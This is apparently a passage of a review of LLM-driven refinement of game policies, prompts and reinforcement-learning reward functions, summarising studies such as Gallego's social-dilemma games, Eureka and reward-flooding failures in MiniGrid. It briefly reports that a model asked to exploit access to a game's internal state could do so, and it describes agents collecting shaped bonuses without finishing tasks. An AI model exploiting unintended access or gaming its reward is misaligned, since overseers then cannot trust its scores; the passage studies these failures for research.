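Refinement seems to help more on some tasks than on others. In NoiseWorld, it didn't improve the best results. In Meta-World, the best policy appeared after one or a few rounds of feedback. In Point Maze, the first candidates weren't good enough, and later rounds improved on them.

As in Carvalho and Nolfi's experiments, though, extra attempts alone would raise the best score, and each round adds ten policies. Suppose that 5% of the policies a model writes from the task description alone would solve the task. The chance that at least one of m policies works is then 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is about 40% for ten policies and 92% for fifty. Five rounds without feedback would therefore also produce a rising curve. Chance variation in the returns can also make the best-scoring policy look better than it is.

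The paper's appendix compares 5, 10 and 20 candidates per round. Five candidates gave lower final returns than 10, while 20 made PromptPO less sample-efficient. This shows that a larger pool helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of refinement from that of repeated sampling, because the number of rounds stayed the same while the total number of policies changed. The paper lacks a suitable control, such as generating the same total number of policies from the original prompt and keeping the best one.

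In experiments on other kinds of program, methods that use performance feedback do not always beat simpler ones. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked models for programs that improve known bounds in mathematics. With a budget of $20 per problem, one simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system for evolving code, on four of nine problems. It had the model write programs independently and kept the best one. A second simple method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

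Independent sampling did much worse in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), where the model wrote programs that define what a reinforcement learning agent observes and is rewarded for. On all four tasks, even the best of 30 independent programs fell far short of the one found through repeated evaluation and revision. On the hardest gridworld, the independent programs led to an average success rate of 0.8%, compared with 76% for the revised program.

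Much of this difference probably comes from how often a first draft works. If only one draft in a thousand works, 30 drafts have about a 3% chance of including one that does. Revision can still succeed if it can find the necessary parts one at a time and each one raises the score.

The tests of HuGo, the system for humanoid robots, come closest to separating the two effects for policies. Across the nine combinations of task and joint controller that Choi and colleagues tested, the best of ten unrefined programs succeeded in an average of 56.3% of trials, a single refined program in 43.9%, and the best of ten refined programs in 79.1%. Choosing among ten unrefined programs therefore worked better than refining one, but refining all ten added another 23 percentage points. That gain took many more attempts, because each program can be edited up to 21 times, which makes up to 220 versions instead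 of ten.

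## Sharing work in a group: what a single score hides

In PromptPO, the model received a few statistics along with each return. Gallego tested what such statistics contribute by having models revise policies with and without them for two group games. In either game, a group can score badly because too few agents are doing a necessary job or because too many are. *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Gallego, 2026), another version of the same paper, includes the prompts and some of the programs.

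### Two games for ten agents

Both games take place on a grid and last 1,000 steps. In Gathering, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after 25 steps. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. The group does best if the agents spread out and leave each other alone.

Cleanup adds a job that benefits every agent but lowers the score of the one who does it. Waste builds up in a river, and apples grow in the nearby orchard only while the river is clean enough. An agent can fire a cleaning beam to remove some waste, but it loses 1 point each time. It can also lose 1 point to fire a penalty beam, which takes 50 points from any agent it hits and removes that agent for 25 steps. An agent that only picks apples earns more than one that cleans, but if nobody cleans, the apples run out.

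Researchers call such games sequential social dilemmas, because what benefits each individual can hurt the group. Gallego's set-up removes much of the dilemma, because all ten agents run the same program and the model's task is to raise their average reward. The remaining problem is how to divide up the work. The program receives each agent's number, from 0 to 9, and can use it to assign different jobs. It also has direct access to the game's internal state. When Gallego asked a model to exploit this access, it could, but he reports no such behaviour in the ordinary runs.

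### Two kinds of feedback

Each refinement round has four phases:

1. The model writes a Python program that chooses an action for each agent.
2. The system checks the program for forbidden operations, such as opening files, and gives it a short trial run.
3. Ten copies of the program play the game together under five random seeds, which determine the chance events.
4. The system puts the program and its results into the next prompt.

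In the reward-only condition, the only result the model receives is the mean reward per agent. In the other condition, it also receives four measures, each with a short definition in words. Both prompts ask for the highest possible reward per agent, so the extra measures are background information rather than goals.

Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step:

U = (1/H) Σᵢ Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the return of agent i and H is the number of steps. Equality compares every agent's return with every other's:

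E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

N is the number of agents. If everyone earns the same positive amount, E is 1. If two agents earn 10 and 0, the differences add up to 20, because the formula counts each pair twice, and E = 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. If they earn 10 and −5, E = 1 − 30/20 = −0.5. When the group's total is positive, a negative E means that at least one agent lost points overall.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect rewards, so it falls if the apples run out early. Peace is the average number of agents still in play at each step.

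With ten agents and 1,000 steps, efficiency is exactly the mean reward divided by 100, so it adds nothing to what the model already receives in the reward-only condition. Any gain from the richer feedback must come from the other three measures or from the definitions.

### What three runs can support

Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran each combination of model, game and feedback three times, with three refinement rounds per run. The table gives mean efficiency, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses.

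| Game and model | First program | Refined, reward only | Refined, with extra measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 (−2.32 to 1.28) | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 (−7.90 to 0.93) | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 (1.90 to 4.46) | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) |
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 (1.52 to 2.02) | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) |

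Refinement clearly helped in Cleanup, where Claude's lowest refined score was above the highest score of its first programs. The lowest score among those first programs, −7.90, was close to the −10 that ten agents would get by firing the cleaning beam every turn.

The case for the extra measures is weaker. Average scores are higher with them in all four rows, but the ranges overlap in every row. In Cleanup, the average is 54% higher for Gemini and 20% higher for Claude, while the two Gathering rows are close to ties. With the extra measures, Claude's best score in Gathering was higher (4.58 instead of 3.56), but its worst was much lower (1.60 instead of 3.39).

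Three runs per condition are too few to establish whether the extra measures help, even if the result had been cleaner. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the extra measures made no difference, all three runs with them would still beat all three without them one time in 20. Testing each program on five seeds doesn't make up for this, because much of the variation comes from which program the model happens to write.

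*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used the same loop, with all four measures, as the starting point in a search for better loops. Before any changes, the loop averaged 1.93 in Cleanup with Gemini and 0.86 with Claude. Gemini's average is much closer to its earlier reward-only result (1.79) than to its earlier result with all four measures (2.75), and Claude's is below both of its earlier results. The comparison is not exact, because the evaluation seeds may have differed, but a gap of this size suggests that the 54% advantage was partly luck.

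### Feedback aliasing

Gallego explains the advantage in Cleanup by "feedback aliasing", in which a single score has the same value for different faults. An invented formula makes the problem easy to see. Suppose that the mean reward depends only on the number of cleaners, n:

reward = 20 − (n − 5)²

The reward is 20 − 4 = 16 with either three or seven cleaners. The model can read the number of cleaners from its own program, but it doesn't know that five is the best number, so it can't tell from a reward of 16 whether to add cleaners or remove them.

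A measure of equality can distinguish the two cases. Suppose that each cleaner ends the game with −10 points and the others share the remaining reward equally. The group's total is 160 in both cases.

| Cleaners | Mean reward | Each cleaner | Each collector | Equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16 | −10 | 27.1 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 16 | −10 | 76.7 | −0.14 |

In the second group, a few agents earn high rewards from the work of many. Sustainability would probably differ too, since with three cleaners the river gets dirtier and the apples may run out early. The model can now reason from these numbers, though it still has to work out what they imply about cleaning.

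A record of earlier scores can also resolve the ambiguity. If the model tries four cleaners after three, the reward rises from 16 to 19, so adding a cleaner helped. The models in PromptPO and in Carvalho and Nolfi's experiments are given several past scores and could make this comparison. Gallego's model gets only the latest results, which makes the reward-only condition unusually hard. Extra measures may matter less in a system that keeps a history.

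Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024) drew a related distinction earlier, in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*. They call feedback directional if it indicates which way to change an answer, as the slope of a curve shows which way is uphill. In the formula above, the slope is +4 at three cleaners and −4 at seven. Nie and colleagues found that language models are especially good at optimizing with such feedback, and built a system that derives it from the record of past attempts.

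Gallego's experiment doesn't test the aliasing explanation directly. It adds all the measures at once, so it can't show which of them helped. Gallego leaves intermediate levels of feedback to future work. The wording of a definition of "peace" or "equality" might also lead a model towards cooperation, regardless of the measures' values. A condition with the definitions but no values would have tested this.

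### What changed in the rules

The paper's excerpts from representative programs illustrate the difference. In Gathering, the program written with extra measures assigns each cell to the agent that can reach it in the fewest steps, taking walls into account. Agents pick the apples in their own territory, wait for more to grow, and never fire.

The reward-only program also divides the map, into vertical strips, but it has several rules for fighting. Agents fire at rivals and chase those they have already hit once. These rules are counterproductive because each "rival" is another copy of the same program, whose apples count towards the same average. Each successful attack uses up turns and removes a worker from the game. Unlike a low reward, a low peace score would point to this fault. Still, Gemini's reward-only programs averaged 4.58 in this game, compared with 4.59, so any fighting in them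 barely lowered the group's average.

In Cleanup, Gallego contrasts fixed cleaning roles under reward-only feedback with a schedule that adapts to pollution. The printed thresholds allow a closer comparison, assuming both programs measure waste the same way.

| Waste level | Cleaners, reward-only program | Cleaners, program with extra measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 2 | 2 |
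| 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 4 | 7 |

The roles in the reward-only program are fixed in that only agents 0, 1, 5 and 6 can ever clean. The number of agents cleaning still rises with pollution, and at 50% pollution it is higher than in the other program. The main weakness is that four cleaners may be too few once the river is very dirty. If so, the apples stop growing and the group can't recover.

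The programs also aim differently. The reward-only program picks the best direction from the agent's current position. The other program searches a 9 × 9 area around the centre of the waste for the position and direction that would clear the most. Better aim could raise the score without changing the number of cleaners, and none of the extra measures is about aim. Some of the difference between these two programs may therefore have little to do with aliasing.

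Neither program divides the cleaning fairly. With extra measures, the lowest-numbered agents always clean first, so agent 0 does the most cleaning and agents 7, 8 and 9 do none. Gemini's average equality in Cleanup did rise from 0.13 to 0.54, but the model had no instruction to increase it.

The follow-up study shows what happens when fairness becomes the goal. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, redesigned the loop around the policy-writing model, including its prompt, feedback and helper functions. It kept a change only if the resulting policies scored higher on a chosen objective. In some runs this was efficiency, and in others it was the return of the worst-off agent. For Gemini in Cleanup, the averages were:

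| Objective | Efficiency | Equality | Return of worst-off agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Worst-off agent's return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

These policies have nearly the same efficiency, but one leaves an agent with a large loss and the other leaves everyone well off. When the objective was efficiency, the coding agent's designs led to policies in which some agents always cleaned. When the objective was the worst-off agent's return, all four runs, two with each policy-writing model, included an explicit way of sharing the work, and three of them rotated the cleaning. In Gemini's best policy, an agent's role depends on its number plus the count of 50-step periods so far, so every agent takes a turn. The coding agent had put a formula for rotation in the policy-writing model's prompt, so the model did not work this out from the performance measures.

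These results are also noisy. The same design could give the worst-off agent 295 points on one set of five seeds and 100 on another. In one run, the coding agent raised the number of seeds to 12.

### Revising the prompt instead of the code

Gallego also compared the loop with GEPA, a method that revises the prompt and leaves the program unchanged. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed GEPA for systems that run on written instructions, such as a chain of prompts that answers questions from several documents. A model reads a record of what the system did, along with the evaluator's score and comments, and rewrites one of the prompts. GEPA tests the new prompt on a few examples and discards it if the score hasn't improved. It also keeps prompts that do best on particular examples, even if their average score is lower, so that later versions can build on different strengths.

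With Gemini and three rounds of revision, GEPA reached an efficiency of 3.45 in Gathering and 0.77 in Cleanup. Its equality in Cleanup was −1.75, so some agents ended with heavy losses while others collected the apples. Gallego compares the efficiency of 0.77 with the 2.75 that Gemini reached by revising its code with extra measures, and concludes that working on the code directly is much more effective.

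GEPA received only the mean reward, so that comparison mixes a difference in feedback with a difference in method. The reward-only loop is a fairer comparison, and it also outperformed GEPA, scoring 4.58 in Gathering and 1.79 in Cleanup. One likely reason is that a model revising its code can keep a rule that works while changing the one next to it. When only the prompt carries over, the model has to rewrite the working rule from the instructions.

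GEPA also lacked much of the feedback it was designed to use. Agrawal and colleagues built it around detailed records and written comments, such as compiler errors or a list of failed criteria, and a reward alone provides none of these. The result is therefore weak evidence of how GEPA would perform with the extra measures.

In the follow-up study, GEPA had more steps and averaged 1.34 in Cleanup with Gemini and 1.04 with Claude. Claude's average is slightly above the unmodified code-revising loop's 0.86, but GEPA used more evaluations. When the objective was the worst-off agent's return, one GEPA run with Claude produced a policy in which everyone cleaned and nobody ate. That policy scored −2.87 on efficiency and a perfect 1.00 on equality, so equality alone can be just as misleading as reward alone.

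### More feedback, and better-chosen feedback

Extra feedback helps only if the model can use it. In the follow-up study, the coding agent discarded 46 of its changes to the loop. Gallego attributes four of those failures to "feedback overload", in which long reports or warnings led the policy-writing model to overcorrect. Similarly, in the car-racing experiment by Zhu and colleagues, progress was steadier with short test results than with the full table of data.

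The quality of the feedback also matters. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) refined programs that direct a language model's work on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. During refinement, a separate judging program supplied scores and written diagnostics in place of the true rewards. The refined programs earned an average reward of 0.697 when the judge followed a fixed rubric, and 0.780 when the judge's own code had first been revised to predict known rewards on other shopping tasks. On new tasks, the averages were 0.701 and 0.792. The gap was smaller when refinement began from a program already tuned to the tasks used to revise the judge.

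The largest reported gain comes from a much longer game. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had coding agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write a policy for a survival game with nine floors and up to 100,000 actions per episode. For ten rounds, the feedback came from whole episodes. The mean return rose from 56 to 84 in four rounds and then stalled, and only 0.29% of episodes reached the last floor. Gallego then gave the agents success rates for each floor, and later let them restart from saved points in the game and test individual goals. The share of episodes reaching the last floor rose to 10.45% after three rounds of floor-by-floor feedback and eventually to 50.49%.

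The eleventh round also used more tokens (pieces of text). The agents wrote about 1.3 million in that round, compared with about 0.74 million in the first ten combined. Gallego therefore ran a control that restarted from the plateau with the eleventh round's token budget but gave the agents only the final goal. It reached 1.46%, compared with 4.74% for the original eleventh round. This suggests that the floor-by-floor feedback helped, although each figure comes from a single search.

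The control also complicates the distinction between scalar and diagnostic feedback. The agent could run the simulator, and it soon began measuring success floor by floor without being told to. A capable agent with access to a simulator can produce much of its own diagnostic feedback.

More detailed measures also brought a new problem. Gallego examined 15 proposed changes from one later round and found that the ones that helped the player more in reaching the next floor tended to help it less in reaching the last one. A hypothetical example in the paper shows how this can happen. One rule completes its part of the journey 90% of the time but leaves the player so weak that only 20% of those successes lead to the final goal, so it reaches the goal 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time overall. Another rule completes its part 80% of the time but leaves the player well supplied, and half of those successes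 lead to the goal, for an overall rate of 40%. Choosing between them by the success rate for that part alone would favor the first rule, even though it reaches the final goal less often.

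## Debugging reward functions that misread the environment

A language model can also write the reward function, a program that scores each move, and leave a reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that scores well. A bad rule in a policy affects play as soon as the policy runs, but a bad line in a reward function changes which behaviour the algorithm reinforces, so its effect appears only in the trained policy, after hundreds or thousands of episodes. For example, a small bonus for every turn spent beside a bush, meant to encourage picking, could train the forager to stand there until the game ends. Poor performance after training is only indirect evidence of a faulty reward function, because a policy can also fail when training is too short.

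*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) automatically revises reward code using training statistics. GPT-4 read a simulated robot's source code and wrote 16 reward functions per round, each of which reported its components separately. Eureka trained a policy with each function, picked the best, and showed GPT-4 how each component and the true task score had changed during training. Its rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. When GPT-4 received only the true score, the average result across nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

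Eureka's prompt also included advice on reading the statistics. If a component hardly changed during training, for instance, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. So even in this early system, the researchers supplied part of the diagnosis.

### Flooding, misunderstanding and weak shaping

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied faulty reward functions mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. According to Farama's MiniGrid documentation, success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps used / steps allowed). An agent that starts by moving at random rarely reaches the goal, so it gets little reward to learn from. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, therefore adds smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping.

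Wang and colleagues identify three ways this goes wrong. The table gives a simplified example of each, where `r` is the reward for the current step. The first faulty line comes from their experiments, and the other two are invented to fit their definitions. The table leaves out the code that limits the key and door bonuses to once per episode.

| Failure | Faulty line | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
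| Reward flooding | `if action == 2: r += 0.02` | `if x > state["max_x"]: r += 0.02; state["max_x"] = x` |
| Misunderstanding the environment or its interface | `if info.get("has_key"): r += 0.2` | `if info["carrying_type"] == "key": r += 0.2` |
| Weak shaping | `if door_opened: r += 0.001` | `if door_opened: r += 0.3` |

In reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function gave the agent a bonus of 0.02 each time it took action 2, which moves it forward. An agent trained with this bonus walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The learning algorithm, PPO, discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so receiving 0.02 at every step forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. Walking in circles is worth somewhat less than 2 because turning earns no bonus. The corrected line gives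 the bonus only when the agent gets further right than before, which can happen only a few times on a small board.

In the second row, the model uses a field, `has_key`, that doesn't exist. Python's `get` returns an empty value for a missing field, so the program runs normally but never adds the bonus. If the model had written `info["has_key"]`, the program would have crashed in the short test before training. A model can also misread a real feature of the environment, for example by taking MiniGrid's action 0, which turns the agent left, for a step in some direction.

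Weak shaping means the bonuses are too small to guide learning. Wang and colleagues found it less often than the other two, and it is hard to distinguish from a failure of the training algorithm.

### From training results to a revision

To test a reward function, Wang and colleagues trained a policy with it for 500 episodes and recorded the success rate and the mean shaped reward. If at least 95% of episodes succeeded, they kept the function. Otherwise, fixed thresholds determined which warning the model received:

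- If the mean reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the warning was that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task.
- If the mean reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, the warning was that the shaping might be too weak.
- A third warning, for stalled progress, required more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never appear after a 500-episode test.

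None of these warnings is specific to interface errors. The `has_key` mistake would probably trigger the warning about weak shaping, but increasing the bonus wouldn't help, because the line never awards it.

The revision prompt contained the current code, the two measurements, any warnings, and a list of mistakes to avoid that stayed the same whatever the results. The list included a ban on per-step bonuses, a note that action 0 turns left and action 2 moves forward, and suggestions that a bonus of 0.1 might be too small and that the model should track progress by position. After up to three revisions, a new policy trained for 3,000 episodes with the final reward function.

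In the published example, the first function gave a reward of 0.01 for every step the agent held the key while the door was shut, so opening the door ended this reward. The test policy succeeded in 29% of episodes. Haiku removed this bonus and added one for reaching a new furthest column, and the success rate rose to 67%. It then raised the one-time bonuses to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploration, which brought the success rate to 78%. The last revision removed the continuous exploration rewards and added a penalty for standing still too long. The final policy reached 99%, though it was also trained for six times as many episodes as the test policies.

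By the paper's thresholds, none of the warnings could have appeared in this run, because the success rate was never below 20%. The first revision removed a per-step bonus and tracked position, as the fixed list recommended. Haiku learned from the test result that the function needed work, but the corrections more likely came from the list.

### The gains and how stable they are

The table gives average success rates (%) over ten seeds, with standard deviations for the two main tasks. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in a random room and pick up a ball behind a locked door, according to Farama's *Key Corridor* page.

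| Task | No shaping | First draft | Refined | Written by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| Fetch a box behind a locked door | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Find a goal in four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

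In DoorKey, the last 39 points of the rise from 2.3% to 97.6% came from refinement, and the rest came from having any shaping at all. In the lava and four-room tasks, shaping hurt performance, and refinement only partly reversed the damage.

The first reward functions the model wrote for DoorKey tended to work very well or hardly at all. When Wang and colleagues trained ten policies with the same reward function, the success rates had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points for ten different reward functions trained with the same seed. Most of the variation in this task therefore comes from which function the model writes, so replacing a bad one can improve the success rate a lot.

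Results on KeyCorridor are much less predictable. Reruns with the default settings, on at most five seeds each, had average success rates between 35% and 71%, all below the headline 86.7%. One ablation removed the warning about stalled progress, which couldn't appear anyway, and the average fell from 71% to 18%. Such a large difference without any effective change to the procedure makes the other three-seed ablations hard to interpret, such as the one in which removing the reward-hacking warning raised the success rate from 71% to 100%.

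### Performance feedback or the supplied list?

A better test, with nine or ten seeds per condition, varied what the model received during refinement:

| Information in the revision prompt | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No revision (first draft) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Measurements and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

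Measurements alone didn't clearly improve on the first draft. Adding the list raised KeyCorridor by 59 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 84. The warnings added another 16, but with an interval of −14 to 47. In DoorKey, neither step had a statistically clear effect, and much of the gap between the last two rows comes from a single seed that reached only 1% without the warnings.

The list might have worked just as well if the model had seen it before writing anything. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting design advice and a full description of the interface in the first prompt. They also added two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

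| Model | DoorKey: first draft | Refined | KeyCorridor: first draft | Refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Haiku's first drafts were about 21 points better on both tasks than with the basic prompt. Refinement raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The most convincing improvement is Opus 5's on KeyCorridor, where four seeds improved and six stayed the same.

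With the full description, none of the first drafts or final functions used an undocumented field or an invalid action number. Documentation was enough to prevent these interface errors, so performance feedback had none to correct.

Performance feedback was more clearly useful for choosing between functions. Wang and colleagues ran the control that was missing from the PromptPO experiments, writing three independent functions, testing each for 500 episodes and keeping the best. The success rate was 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Refinement's averages were higher, but the differences could be due to chance. In another control, with Haiku, they tested two drafts, revised the better one twice without warnings, and kept the best of the four functions. This averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnostic refinement with the same budget,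 but these differences were not significant either.

Extra training doesn't explain the gains, because the first drafts reached only 57.9% on DoorKey and 54.8% on KeyCorridor even with as many training episodes as the whole refinement procedure used.

### False alarms in MuJoCo

The thresholds assume that a task has a clear point of success. Two robot-arm tasks in MuJoCo have one, and refinement gave mixed results on them. On Reacher, the success rate was 77.0% with the first-draft functions, 73.7% with the refined ones, and 65.0% without shaping. On the harder FetchReach, the success rate with the refined functions was 12.8%, about twice the rate without shaping.

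Hopper and HalfCheetah reward a simulated body for moving forward, and no event counts as success. The program therefore recorded a success rate of zero alongside a mean reward of around 2,000, which triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

Wang and colleagues replaced this warning with one based on whether the return fell or stalled during the test. The false alarms stopped, but the results hardly improved. HalfCheetah's return was 2,215 with the new warnings, 2,040 with the old ones and 2,190 for the first drafts. Hopper's was 472 with the new warnings and 525 with the old ones. With its ordinary reward and no language model, Hopper reached a return of 882 when training ran for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000. The policy mainly needed longer training, which revising the reward could not provide.

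### Catching errors before training

Checking a reward program for undefined variables before training avoids wasting compute on a program that can't run. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that 48% of the reward programs written with an earlier method, Text2Reward, failed to run, often because they used undefined variables. Eureka's prompt forbids new input variables, but 17% of its programs failed in the same comparison. Sun and colleagues' own system, CARD, runs each program briefly before training and asks for a new one if it crashes. Its failure rate was 12%.

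In *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the environment's source code before designing any rewards and lists the available variables with their names, types, shapes and uses. This list guides the design and is used to check for undefined variables. If a reward function still crashes, the model receives the error trace and has to find the cause before planning the next revision. MLREF builds each reward function as a weighted sum of named parts, keeps useful parts for later rounds, and returns to the best earlier set of parts if a revision fails.

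MLREF had the highest average performance in both groups of tasks, locomotion and manipulation, although it came first on only six of the 17 individual tasks. Removing all reflection, including the list of variables, cut performance on three tasks to an average of 53.3% of the full system's. Because Liu and colleagues removed all the reflection at once, this result doesn't show how much the variable check contributed.

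*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang et al., 2025) used a simpler method for a robot hand with over 70 variables. The prompt's example function listed every variable's name and type, which greatly reduced code failures. With GPT-4o, the hand learned to rotate objects only when the model was also allowed to scale the bonus for success and the penalty for failure. The success rate was 84% with both changes and 0% with either one alone.

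A check for undefined variables can't detect when the model misinterprets a variable that exists. If the model reads the third number in a list of observations as a speed when it is an angle, the code still passes this check and runs. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) addresses this by having one agent match each position in the list to its name before another writes the reward function.

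CARD also tests a revised reward function on recorded episodes, and skips training if successful episodes don't usually score higher per step than failures. Averaging per step keeps long failures from scoring higher just because they are long, but it could also hide flooding. Suppose a success takes 20 steps and earns 1.4 in total, while a failure earns 0.02 on each of 500 steps. The failure earns more in total, with 10 points, but the success scores higher per step, at 0.07 compared with 0.02.

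Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends potential-based shaping, in which the model scores situations and the agent receives the change in score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the model's score for a situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after a move, and γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so walking in circles earns nothing extra. A bad Φ can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. But a Φ that depends on `has_key` would still give the agent no credit for finding the key.

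## Testing rules one at a time

A rollout runs all of a policy's rules together, so its return can't show what any one rule contributes. Comparing two policies that differ in a single rule can isolate that rule's effect, but it takes more rollouts than most refinement loops run.

As an illustration, suppose that a policy has a mean return of 100 and that adding one bad rule lowers the mean to 90. Chance events give the return of a single rollout a standard deviation of 30 in both cases. If an experimenter runs each policy five times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

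30 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 19

The true difference of 10 is about half as large, so the policy with the bad rule gets the higher average about 30% of the time. With 20 rollouts each, the number Carvalho and Nolfi used for the cart, this would still happen about 15% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of rollouts needed for a reliable comparison:

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² ≈ 2 × 7.85 × 30² / 10² ≈ 141

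Here n is the number of rollouts for each policy, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true difference. 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because δ is squared, detecting the effect of a rule that lowers the score by 5 points instead of 10 would take about 565 rollouts for each policy.

The test needs fewer runs if both policies start from the same positions, because a hard start lowers both returns. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.8, about 28 pairs are enough.

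### Picking the luckiest candidate

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring of several candidates also tends to overestimate the winner's true mean. Suppose that ten policies all have a true mean of 100 and that each gets five rollouts, so each average has a standard deviation of about 13.4. The highest of the ten averages will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true mean, or about 121. Luck adds 21 points, twice as many as the bad rule removes. PromptPO runs the same risk when it chooses among ten candidates, and the risk is greater when the task is noisier.

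Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula for the rest:

overstatement = (1 − h²) κ √(s² + e²), where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

If the true quality of ten candidates has a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 13.4 points, the candidate with the highest measured score appears to be 26 points better than the average candidate but is really only about 9 points better.

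Hu and Tang measured the problem in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for three tasks, two on sorting questions into categories and one on school mathematics. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. With 16 test items, the final version's score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 items the loop never used. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

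One response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, planted a harmful instruction in a model's prompt and had a second model suggest edits. A rule of keeping every edit that raised the score accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve performance on new questions. When no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied by chance, the same rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not improve performance.

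PACE gives the old and new prompts the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the new prompt gets a question right, and halves it when only the old one does. It accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new prompt is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. In the runs with the planted instruction, PACE removed that instruction and made no other change.

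That instruction was easy to catch, because removing it raised accuracy by 57 percentage points in one model and 74 in another. Strict tests are less useful for small gains, and they don't make up for a shortage of data. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 items, on one of the sorting tasks, a conventional paired test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below simply keeping the best score, because it rejected too many real improvements. Hu and Tang also tested two more elaborate rules, and neither improved complete runs.

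The total gain is easier to estimate without bias. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still about as large as many of the gains.

### Switching individual rules on and off

Testing five rules separately, with 141 rollouts for each policy in each comparison, would take 1,410 rollouts. Switching each rule on or off at random in every rollout would take only 282. Each rule would be on in about half of them, so the same data could be used for all five comparisons, though the other rules would add some noise.

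In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this design in ASSAY, a system that tests written rules for agents that do errands in simulated apps for shopping, payments and email. ASSAY draws 12 random subsets of the rules, including each rule with probability 0.4, and runs each subset on 15 tasks. A rule's effect on a task is the success rate with the rule minus the success rate without it.

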